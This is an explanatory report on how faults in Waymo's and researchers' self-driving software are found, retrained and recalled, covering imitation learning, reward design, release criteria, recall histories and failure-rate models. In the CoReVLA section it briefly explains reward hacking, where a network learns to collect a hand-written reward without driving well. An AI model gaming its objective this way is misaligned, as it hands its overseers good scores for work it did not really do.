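Once engineers can reproduce a failure in simulation, they have to choose how to fix it. For the car that braked late when a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, the developer could retrain the network to slow down sooner, write a rule that caps the car's speed beside parked cars, or stop sending cars down that street at busy times.

### Six possible repairs

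| Repair | What it would mean for the parked-car failure | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| More training data | Add examples of cars slowing down early beside parked cars | Failures that recur in many places and forms |
| A changed training objective | Penalise fast driving past hidden gaps more heavily | Scenes the network understands but handles with too little or too much caution |
| A written rule | Cap the speed beside a row of parked cars | Clear limits that hold nearly everywhere |
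| A map edit | Mark a school's drop-off area on the map | Fixed features of one place |
| A narrower operating domain | Avoid the street during school drop-off | Known weaknesses that have no other repair yet |
| A question to remote staff | No use, because the car has under two seconds to react | A stopped car that cannot interpret the scene |

Only new training data and a new objective change what the network has learned. The other repairs change the limits on the network's output, the information it receives, the places the car drives or the help the car can get.

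Engineers can often make a quicker repair while they retrain the model. A speed cap beside parked cars would help at once, but not where a hedge hides a child. Waymo has had to repair, after release, how its cars stop for school buses with their stop arms out, although the law defines that behaviour and it seems well suited to a rule. A map edit helps only in the place it describes, and it has to stay current. Waymo says its AI-driven mapping system updates its maps continuously.

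Narrowing the domain is the most dependable repair, because a car can't fail on a street it never enters, but riders lose service there. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes how the company approves its releases. It gives driving in denser fog as an example of a new ability that a company can leave out of a release until it is confident enough.

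### Asking a person for help

When a Waymo car can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote team called Fleet Response. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo chose not to let the team drive the car, so it can stay safe without the constant connection that remote driving would require. Waymo (2025) states that the car does not rely solely on what the team tells it, so it can also disregard a bad answer.

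This works only if the software detects that it needs help. In the parked-car example, nothing triggered a request until it was too late. The system also needs enough staff to respond when many cars request help at once, as can happen in a power cut.

If the developer saves a car's question and the answer as a training example, the network may learn to handle the scene alone. Otherwise, the answer helps only that car on that occasion, and the next car in the same situation will need the same help.

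### Why copying good driving is not enough

The simplest way to retrain a driving network is imitation learning, which means training it to copy recordings of good driving. If a network trained this way drifts 30 centimetres too close to the kerb, it will have seen few examples of steering back, because good drivers are rarely that close. It may then steer further off course, where the scene looks even less like its training data.

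Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a network chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, and each wrong step costs at most 1. Over *T* steps, its extra cost compared with the expert can be as high as

*T*²ε

The network has *T* chances to make a first mistake, each with probability ε, and may then get up to *T* further steps wrong. With ten decisions a second, a ten-second manoeuvre has 100 steps. If the network errs once in 10,000 decisions, the bound is one wrong step per manoeuvre, compared with an expected 0.01 if mistakes didn't compound. The bound describes the worst case, and mistakes compound less in ordinary driving, but collecting more recordings of good driving doesn't remove the problem.

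Ross and his co-authors' remedy is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. They let the network drive and record the situations it gets itself into. An expert then gives the right action for each one, and they add these examples to all the earlier data, retrain the network and let it drive again. After enough rounds, the extra cost of the best version is at most

*uT*ε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single network on the situations collected over all the rounds, and *u* is the most extra cost one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver can quickly recover from any mistake, *u* is small and the total grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. But even a good driver can't recover from some mistakes, such as pulling out in front of a lorry, so *u* can be as large as *T*, and then the guarantee is no better than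 for plain copying.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space. A network trained only to copy a human player's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell after fifteen. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., a network trained only to copy the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

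A kart that falls off the track can simply be put back, but nobody can let an unfinished network make its own mistakes among pedestrians. Road data supplies only parts of what DAgger needs. In shadow mode the owner drives, so the car never gets into the situations the network would have caused. A takeover starts from a situation the software reached, and the driver then demonstrates a recovery. Driverless cars record everything their software gets into, but people or other software have to supply the right action afterwards because no expert is there to show it. That full record gives some theoretical support to Waymo's claim that driverless miles are irreplaceable, though supervised miles driven by the software have much of the same value up to the takeover.

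### Rewarding good driving in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the network learns by driving in a simulator instead of copying anyone. A formula turns the outcome of each drive into a number called the reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Because the network's mistakes play out in simulation, it can learn to recover from them without hurting anybody. The simulation must be closed-loop, meaning that other drivers react to what the car does, or the network would learn that they never react.

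*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical reward, which adds terms for speed and progress along the route and subtracts a penalty for collisions. The sizes of these terms strongly affect what the network learns. Suppose driving past a hidden gap quickly earns one point more than driving past it slowly, a pedestrian steps out once in 1,000 passes, and only the fast car hits him. With a collision penalty of 100 points, fast driving gains 1 point per pass and loses an average of 0.1, so the network learns to drive fast. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the average loss is 10 points per pass, and the network learns to slow down. If the penalty is much higher, it may learn not to pass at all.

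### Two experiments with takeovers

Zhou and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, started with 2,843 takeovers of test cars in Beijing and Guangzhou. In a simulator, they rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road and 100 in which a car overtakes the automated car and cuts back in sharply.

Their method looks for the moment when things began to go wrong. A prediction model, trained on situations the driving network has already encountered, generates 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user one second ahead. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01 per cent, the software treats that moment as the start of the cause. For example, a pedestrian the model expected to wait may speed up. If every road user behaved as predicted, the software assumes the driver took over for no important reason and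 skips the case.

In some training runs, the pedestrian then repeats the recorded dash. In others, a traffic model controls him from that moment and he may behave normally, so the network doesn't learn to treat every pedestrian as reckless. The team trained on at most five cases of each kind and tested on all the cases. The table compares this method with training on plain replays of the recordings and with a version that picked the starting moment at random. Cars that neither collided nor passed the test got stuck.

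| Training method | Rushing pedestrian or cyclist: collided / stuck / passed | Sharp cut-in: collided / stuck / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 45% / 0% / 55% | 42% / 0% / 58% |
| Random starting moment | 12% / 39% / 49% | 35% / 15% / 50% |
| DRARL | 0% / 18% / 82% | 6% / 13% / 81% |

DRARL clearly beat both alternatives. Starting the training scene at the takeover produced almost no improvement, which confirms that a takeover usually comes several moments after the mistake. Zhou and colleagues also claim that their method keeps the car from becoming too cautious, but their figures only partly support this. The car trained on plain replays never got stuck, while the DRARL car got stuck in 18 and 13 per cent of the tests.

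The method also covers only some failures. If the software brakes late for a pedestrian who crosses normally, the prediction model won't flag anything unusual, so the method misses the case. The network received the exact positions and speeds of nearby people, so the experiment can't show whether such training helps when the cameras miss someone.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025), mostly at Tongji University in Shanghai, trained a driving model on human takeovers without writing a reward function. In *CoReVLA*, they began with a general model that processes images and text, trained it further on questions and answers about driving, and let it drive in a simulator. When it crashed or got stuck, they replayed the scene with a person in a virtual-reality headset, who took over when the situation became dangerous.

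Each takeover gave them a pair of actions for the same scene, the model's and the person's. They used a method called direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to score the preferred action higher. The probability that the model prefers the human action is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(*g*₊ − *g*₋)))

where *g*₊ and *g*₋ are its scores for the human action and its own earlier one, and β sets how sharply a difference in scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, a lead of two points for the human action gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability. Fang and colleagues chose the method partly because a network can learn to collect a hand-written reward without driving well, which researchers call reward hacking.

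After retraining, the model's driving score on a set of difficult simulated routes rose from 53.26 to 72.18 out of 100, and the share of routes it completed successfully rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In one scene, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a broken-down vehicle. The original model treated the lane change as extra room and kept its speed, while the retrained model moved over in time.

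The improvement is large but was measured on very few routes, probably ten, judging by the test set's name (Dev10) and the round percentages. If so, success rose from two routes to five. The claim that the model beat all its rivals is weaker still, because most of the rivals' scores come from a different set of routes. Both experiments ran entirely in simulation, and neither tested whether the retrained network had become worse at ordinary driving.

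### Waymo's learning loops and the path checker

Waymo combines both approaches. In its "inner loop", the driving software learns by reinforcement in simulation, and the Critic's judgements help supply the rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, Waymo retrains the software on better alternatives to driving that the Critic flagged on the road. This resembles DAgger, since the software drives into the situations itself and receives the right action later. The main difference is that another model, not a human expert, judges most of the driving.

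As with the Critic, Waymo first trains a large "teacher" version of the driving network, then a smaller "student" that copies it. Only the student runs in the car. This method, called distillation, lets Waymo use much more computing power for training than a car could carry, but a fix can be lost in the copying. If the teacher has learned to slow down beside parked cars but the student copies this a little less well at dusk, tests on the teacher would miss the problem. The student therefore needs its own tests, which is one reason to judge each release as a complete system.

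A separate layer, which Waymo calls a "hard backstop", checks each proposed path and can stop some bad plans that no one had thought to train against. A new check also takes effect everywhere at once, without changing the driving network's weights.

Waymo also calls the layer independent, but like the Critic, it may miss the same things as the driving software. Waymo says the list of objects the layer relies on comes from the same underlying model, so the layer may accept a path through a pedestrian the model missed. Waymo publishes no figures on how often the layer rejects a path or wrongly accepts one.

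### How a fix breaks something else

The networks trained from random starting moments collided less than those trained on replays, but they got stuck in up to 39 per cent of the tests. Regressions usually take this form, and anyone who counted only collisions would have called these networks an improvement.

The basic protection against regressions is a permanent set of tests that includes the failures engineers have already fixed. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies*, individual developers at Waymo can also run new software on old driving logs, so they can find a regression long before a release. The company measures crashes, trips completed without a driver and obedience to traffic rules, because a change that improves one of these can easily harm another.

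Adding up results can hide regressions. Suppose an old version has 20 minor collisions and one serious collision, and a new version has 10 minor and two serious ones over the same number of simulated miles. The total falls from 21 to 12. If a serious collision counts as much as 20 minor ones, the weighted total rises from 40 to 50, and the new version is worse. Favarò and colleagues describe separate collision rates for each level of severity, which avoids having to agree on weights.

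In Waymo's tests of urgent situations, better results in some scenes can still make up for worse results in others. Favarò and colleagues explain that each scene counts for or against the software depending on whether it does better or worse than a reference driver, and that each group of scenes gets a single score, which must reach a minimum to pass. A new version could therefore hit a pedestrian whom the old one avoided and still pass, if it improved enough in the rest of the group. Engineers would have to catch that case another way, such as through the separate review of bugs.

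For each release, Waymo also compiles a "hillclimbing report" of quick measures that show whether the software moved in the intended direction. The report informs the release decision but doesn't determine it. That seems wise, because engineers who work on a fixed set of measures for long enough may improve the measures more than the driving.

As a last protection, Waymo releases new software gradually, installing it on part of the fleet and watching it closely before extending it. This catches common faults but not rare ones. A tenth of Waymo's fleet drives about 400,000 miles a week, so a fault that appears once in 100,000 miles would show up about four times in the first week. But if serious crashes doubled from one to two in every 10 million miles, those cars would have one about every twelve weeks, and nobody could tell from one crash that the rate had changed.

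### Twelve criteria for a release

Waymo's standard for a release is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from industry safety standards. Some risk always remains, and the standard allows for it. The twelve criteria apply to new areas and new vehicles as well as software updates, and Favarò and colleagues list them in full.

| Criterion | What Waymo looks for |
|---|---|
| System safety | Staff have analysed hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and dealt with those above a risk target |
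| Cybersecurity | Staff have rated weaknesses by how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Each requirement passes measurable tests, and staff track the risk from any that don't |
| Collision avoidance testing | The software does well enough against a reference driver when other people cause the danger |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, compare acceptably with human drivers' and with earlier releases |
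| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars stay within target rates |
| Rules of the road | The software passes tests on traffic rules and meets targets for the most important ones |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists meets its targets |
| High severity | Tests cover foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and staff estimate how many are still unknown |
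| Conservative severity estimates | Staff have dealt with reported bugs, rating each by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Managers have reviewed each remaining risk above "very low", and staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Staff monitor cars on the road and can suspend all or part of the service |

Several of these criteria measure whether people have done their work, not how the car drives. No criterion outranks the others, and Waymo does not combine them into one number. Senior staff weigh them together, though a single event has blocked a release. Senior staff also decide how to release the software, and can limit the fleet's total miles, exclude certain conditions, or allow more miles in a city with familiar weather than in one with heavier rain.

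Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the results for each release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. A Safety Board, which includes executives, approves both the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after a bad result. But Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numbers for the twelve criteria, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a release passed easily or narrowly, or whether a target was demanding.

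### Who checks the checkers

Waymo also keeps a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its way of judging releases is sound. Each criterion forms a branch of the argument. The team that writes the safety case did not develop the evaluation methods. The owners of those methods check that it describes them correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. This separation should catch honest mistakes and wishful thinking, but because all of these people work for Waymo, it can't fully protect against pressure on the whole company, such as a promised launch date.

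TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's safety case programme by reading its policies and interviewing its staff. Waymo announced in November 2025 that the programme had followed industry guidance and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for safety cases. TÜV SÜD also spent several days observing the remote assistance operation and found that it matched the industry's recommended practice. These audits are good evidence that Waymo has a real process and follows it, but because they covered the programmes, they don't show that any particular software version drives safely.

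State regulators in California decide which kinds of service Waymo may offer. In a letter to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger transport, Waymo (2024) lists four approvals between July 2019 and August 2023, from a trial with a driver in the car to the deployment of driverless cars. These approvals were for programmes, and Waymo has since updated its software many times without needing a new approval for each version.

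## Waymo's software recalls and whether the fixes held

Regulators do not approve each new version of Waymo's software, so outsiders usually learn of a fault only after the version is on the road. Recalls are the best public record of these faults. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and remedy it, and when the defect is in driving software, the remedy is normally an update. Waymo's cars get the update without going to a garage, and Waymo owns them all, so it has no customers to notify. Its notices to NHTSA give the date it found the fault and describe what it did and when, so outsiders can check whether the same failure came back.

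Waymo had filed at least eight recalls by the end of November 2026. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted six by June, including early ones over towed vehicles and utility poles, and Waymo filed two more on 19 November. The school-bus recall is the best documented.

### How cars began to pass stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas, as elsewhere in the US, must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, is out. Waymo's software is also designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With this version, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way while the lights were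 still flashing.

Waymo gave this explanation in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault was a regression, since the feature for priority vehicles had not caused it until the prediction method changed. Testing could easily have missed it, because the cars did slow down or stop for the bus and would have passed a test that ended at that point.

Waymo deployed the version widely in mid-September. On 22 September one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo says it found this event through its own monitoring. It later identified the event as the first known case.

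CBT News gives the same date for an incident in Atlanta in which a Waymo car drove around a bus that was letting children off. A local television station, WXIA-TV, showed the footage that month, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA wrote that the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of the bus near the children, turned left and passed the stop arm on the other side. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. If so, the Atlanta car had a different problem from cars that detected the signals, stopped and then moved off. The two accounts may not describe the same event.

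NHTSA opened an investigation of an estimated 2,000 cars on 17 October. Media reports prompted it, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week by then, and the agency thought there had very likely been other incidents. Waymo replied that it had already improved how its cars stopped for school buses and that more updates were coming.

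In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing stopped buses more often and traced the increase to the August release. On 30 October a company committee approved a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the last cars received it eight weeks after the first known event.

The Austin school district, whose buses can carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars from the start of the school year to about 20 November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that five of the violations came in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet.

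Waymo linked 12 citations to the faulty release, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had counted 19 violations, so at least seven of those either had another cause or did not lead to a citation.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it solved the problem. On 1 December, after a twentieth citation, the district published its videos, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the next day, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The company filed the recall notice for 3,067 cars on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished installing the fix. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), its chief safety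 officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area", but he gave no figures to support this.

### Violations after the school-bus fix

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and there was no crash.

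The November hotfix could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and a person then gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's cars are not supposed to rely solely on such answers, so the software either gave this one too much weight or could not recognise the signals on its own. If Waymo also uses such answers for training and no one corrected this one, the network could learn from it that a bus loading children had no active signals.

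The incident also happened during the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to drive. Two days later, Austin reported another incident involving a bus on a route for students with special needs.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. The agency has made no finding about why.

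Austin had recorded at least 14 violations before November 2025. If NHTSA's count includes them, the majority that occurred after the fix would be at least 15 violations, well above the few Austin cases that became public in December and January.

The hotfix may have lowered the rate of incidents per mile, even though most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, while the investigation continued for almost a year after the hotfix. But cars still passed school buses, so the hotfix probably removed one cause and left others, such as signals hidden from the car's angle or a mistake by remote staff.

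Waymo told The Straits Times that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, something Waymo did after the hotfix probably helped. But citations are an imperfect measure, because the first known event, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. Schools were also closed for part of the period since March.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but it only slowed the car and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), this could happen on any higher-speed road, and the recall covered 3,791 cars.

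Waymo's researchers had already listed flooded roads among the rare situations they searched for when they built their long-tail dataset in 2025. In the April case, the car perceived the hazard correctly but then responded to it wrongly.

Waymo's first fix, made in less than a day, used weather-based controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving in places and at times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Such limits work only if the company can predict where roads will flood. The restrictions seem to have missed some floods, because in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas after its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

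Waymo said in its 6 May notice that it was still developing the final remedy, and it is not clear whether the company has since completed it.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began running driverless taxis on California freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to make its cars more aware of closures.

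On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the roadworks or did not recognise the roadworks at all. Better information about planned closures might have helped in Phoenix, but it would not necessarily have kept a car from steering between cones to avoid another hazard.

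Elliot Slade, a passenger, posted a video and wrote that his car had sped up among construction trucks and that police had chased it (SFist, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June and installed new software on 3,871 cars between 16 and 29 June. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

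Waymo had a final remedy this time, but it did not hold. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, after three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV noted that these incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car site AutoSpies that relays Waymo's notice, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The earlier recall cited 13 in April and May. These totals don't show whether the rate changed, because neither comes with freeway mileage and Waymo had expanded its California service in August.

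On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes. By then it had suspended freeway rides in every US market and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The California DMV will lift its freeway ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

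Several cars made the same mistake on the same day in Phoenix, in the Bay Area and near Burlingame. Waymo's cars run the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. Engineers who count these incidents should group them into a handful of separate situations. Shared software also means that a good fix reaches the whole fleet within weeks.

### Hand signals, barriers and the power cut

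The other recall of 19 November concerned police officers directing traffic. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal to stop at a junction. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The driving software evidently stopped following the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. Both November recalls cover 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

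An older recall concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and later that month cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo said it had already found the problem and was working on updates. It wrote that a release installed across its fleet by 26 December 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. Waymo also told NHTSA of nine more collisions, the last on 11 December, while it was still installing that release. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury.

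Waymo recalled the old software in May 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations", more than four months after all 1,212 cars had received the remedy. The barrier fix has probably held, since none of the later recalls concern barriers. The fleet is also nearly four times as large now, which gives any remaining fault more chances to appear. Still, the absence of a later recall is only indirect evidence, and the evidence that the early fixes for towed vehicles and utility poles held is equally indirect.

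Waymo did not issue a recall over the stoppages during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A stopped car may not look like a safety defect, even if hundreds of them block a city's streets. Without a recall, Waymo did not have to file a chronology or describe a remedy, so much less is publicly known about the stoppages than about the recalled defects. CBS News also reports that Waymo cars disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks, though that may have had a different cause.

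### Who noticed, and what held

The last column of the table counts a fix as having held if the cars stopped making the mistake, whatever the cause, because that is what matters to people on the road. A company can call a fix successful once it has removed the cause it identified, even if the cars still make the mistake for another reason.

| Failure | Who noticed | Time to repair | Kind of repair | Did it hold? |
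|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, gates and similar barriers | Waymo, by its own account, and NHTSA from crash reports | About two years from the first collision NHTSA cited | Software update | Probably |
| Passing stopped school buses | Waymo's monitoring, an Atlanta television station and Austin's schools | Eight weeks from the first known event | Urgent software update | No, though Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |
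| Stoppages in the San Francisco power cut | The public and the press | Unclear | Unclear, with no recall | Unclear |
| Flooded roads | Waymo | Same day for the first remedy; final remedy unclear | Limits on where and when cars drive, and map changes | Apparently not in full, since cars entered flooded streets in May |
| Freeway construction zones | Waymo and a passenger | Eleven weeks from the first event | Temporary freeway limits, then a software update | No, which led to a second recall |
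| Police hand signals | Known from a crash | Six months | Software update | Too early to tell |

Waymo's recall notices suggest that the company usually knew about a failure before outsiders pressed it to act. This is plausible because its cars record everything they do, but most of the evidence comes from Waymo's own chronology. The Atlanta footage nevertheless prompted the federal investigation in which NHTSA later found that most incidents came after the fix.

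Outsiders contributed most after Waymo had announced a repair. Waymo said in October 2025 that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses, and in early December that its November update had made them better at this than human drivers. Videos and reports from the Austin school district let the public test those claims. The district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles illegally passing them, but few other driving mistakes are recorded independently. A car that turned slightly too close to people at a crossing might do so hundreds of times before anyone complained, and only Waymo's own monitoring could show whether an update had stopped it.

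## How fast failures run out in a long tail

A recall addresses one failure at a time. How quickly a fleet's failures run out depends on how many types there are and how often each occurs. A small model shows how much these two factors matter.

### Two fleets with the same starting rate

Suppose failure type *i*, such as stopping for a stop sign on a billboard, occurs at random λᵢ times per mile, and the developer fixes each type for good the first time it happens. The chance that a type has not yet occurred after *n* miles is e^(−λᵢ*n*). Adding up the types gives the expected rate of failures that remains:

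*R*(*n*) = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ*n*)

Two fleets each start with 100 failures per million miles. One has 100 types of failure, each occurring once in a million miles. The other has a long tail of about 115 types, with rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in 100,000 miles to one in 10 billion.

| Miles driven | Short list: failures per million miles | Long tail: failures per million miles | Long tail: types not yet seen |
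|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| 1 million | 37 | 10 | 86 |
| 5 million | 0.67 | 2 | 70 |
| 50 million | Practically nil | 0.2 | 47 |
| 500 million | Practically nil | 0.02 | 25 |

The long-tail fleet improves faster at first because it soon meets its most common failures. Its failure rate per mile then falls as roughly 10/*n*, where *n* is the total miles driven, so each tenfold cut takes ten times as many total miles. At Waymo's recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, going from 0.2 to 0.02 failures per million miles would take more than two years.

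The model treats all failures as equally serious, and its results depend on how a "type" of failure is defined. If the fix for Andy Weedman's billboard also covers stop signs on T-shirts and lorries, one sighting removes several types. A developer whose fixes generalise well therefore has fewer types to work through.

### Fixes that fail and releases that add faults

Fixes don't always hold, as Waymo found with school buses. If each occurrence leads to a lasting fix with probability *q*, the remaining rate becomes

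*R*(*n*) = Σ λᵢ e^(−*q*λᵢ*n*)

With *q* = 0.5, either fleet needs twice as many miles to reach any given rate. *q* also has to include the chance that someone notices the failure. If nobody ever notices a type of failure, its *q* is zero and no amount of driving removes it.

New releases can also add failures. Suppose each release adds *b* new types, and the fleet drives *m* miles between releases. Each new type occurs 1/*q* times on average before a fix holds, so in the long run the new types cause

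*b* / (*qm*)

failures per mile. How rare each new type is does not affect this long-run average, although a rare type takes longer to show up. The table adds one new fault every 5 million miles, each occurring about once in a million miles.

| Assumption | Fleet | After 5 million miles | After 50 million | After 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fix works | Short list | 0.67 | Practically nil | Practically nil |
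| Every fix works | Long tail | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Half of fixes work | Short list | 8.2 | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| Half of fixes work | Long tail | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Every fix works, but releases add faults | Short list | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Every fix works, but releases add faults | Long tail | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |

By 500 million miles, the new faults cause ten times as many failures as the original long tail does. At that point the developer would gain far more from catching regressions before release than from driving more miles.

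### Fitting a curve to the failures

In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that cumulative failures plotted against cumulative operating time often fell on a straight line if both axes were logarithmic. Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army's AMSAA, later turned this into a probability model. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures after *n* miles is *an*^*b* and the failure rate at that point is *abn*^(*b*−1). The system isn't improving if *b* is 1, and if *b* is 0.5, a tenfold cut in the rate takes 100 times as many miles.

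The basic model produces the same curve when rarer types are more numerous. For *b* = 0.5, each tenfold step in rarity must contain about 3.2 times as many types as the step before. The fleet with 115 types has equal numbers in each step, and its failures closely follow the Musa-Okumoto model, another standard curve, in which cumulative failures grow with the logarithm of the miles.

Researchers have fitted such curves to California's disengagement reports, so their results share the weaknesses of that data. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that outsiders can't choose the right curve in advance because they know too little about how the cars learn. A follow-up, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), tested forecasts on 51 months of Waymo's data and improved them by correcting for the errors in earlier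 forecasts.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) adjusted for each car's daily mileage and compared standard curves with a more flexible one. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), that study covered Waymo, Cruise, Pony.ai and Zoox and found improvement at some of them. The fitted curves are reasonable evidence about frequent failures, but failure types too rare to have appeared in the data cannot affect them.

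Another method estimates the rate of failures from types not yet seen, using the number of types seen exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in the 1950s and credited it to Alan Turing. In the basic model, the expected number of types whose situation has come up exactly once in *n* miles is Σ λᵢ*n* e^(−λᵢ*n*), which equals *n* × *R*(*n*). Dividing the number of types seen once by the miles therefore estimates the remaining rate. If ten types had each been seen once in 50 million miles, the estimated rate of failures from unseen types would be 0.2 per million miles.

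In the long-tail fleet, the number of failure types seen exactly once stays at about ten as the cars drive more miles, until the rarest types start to run out. In the short-list fleet, it falls to about three after 5 million miles and then to zero. A developer could use this count to judge which kind of fleet it has.

The method has practical problems. Engineers must keep counting a situation after they have fixed the car's response to it, which means searching the logs for later encounters. If they sort failures into finer categories, more types will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. The count also misses failures that nobody noticed.

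### What miles without a death can prove

Outsiders can't see a company's list of failure types, so they usually ask whether the cars are safe enough overall. If deaths occur at rate λ per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*n* is about 3. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, its developer can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile.

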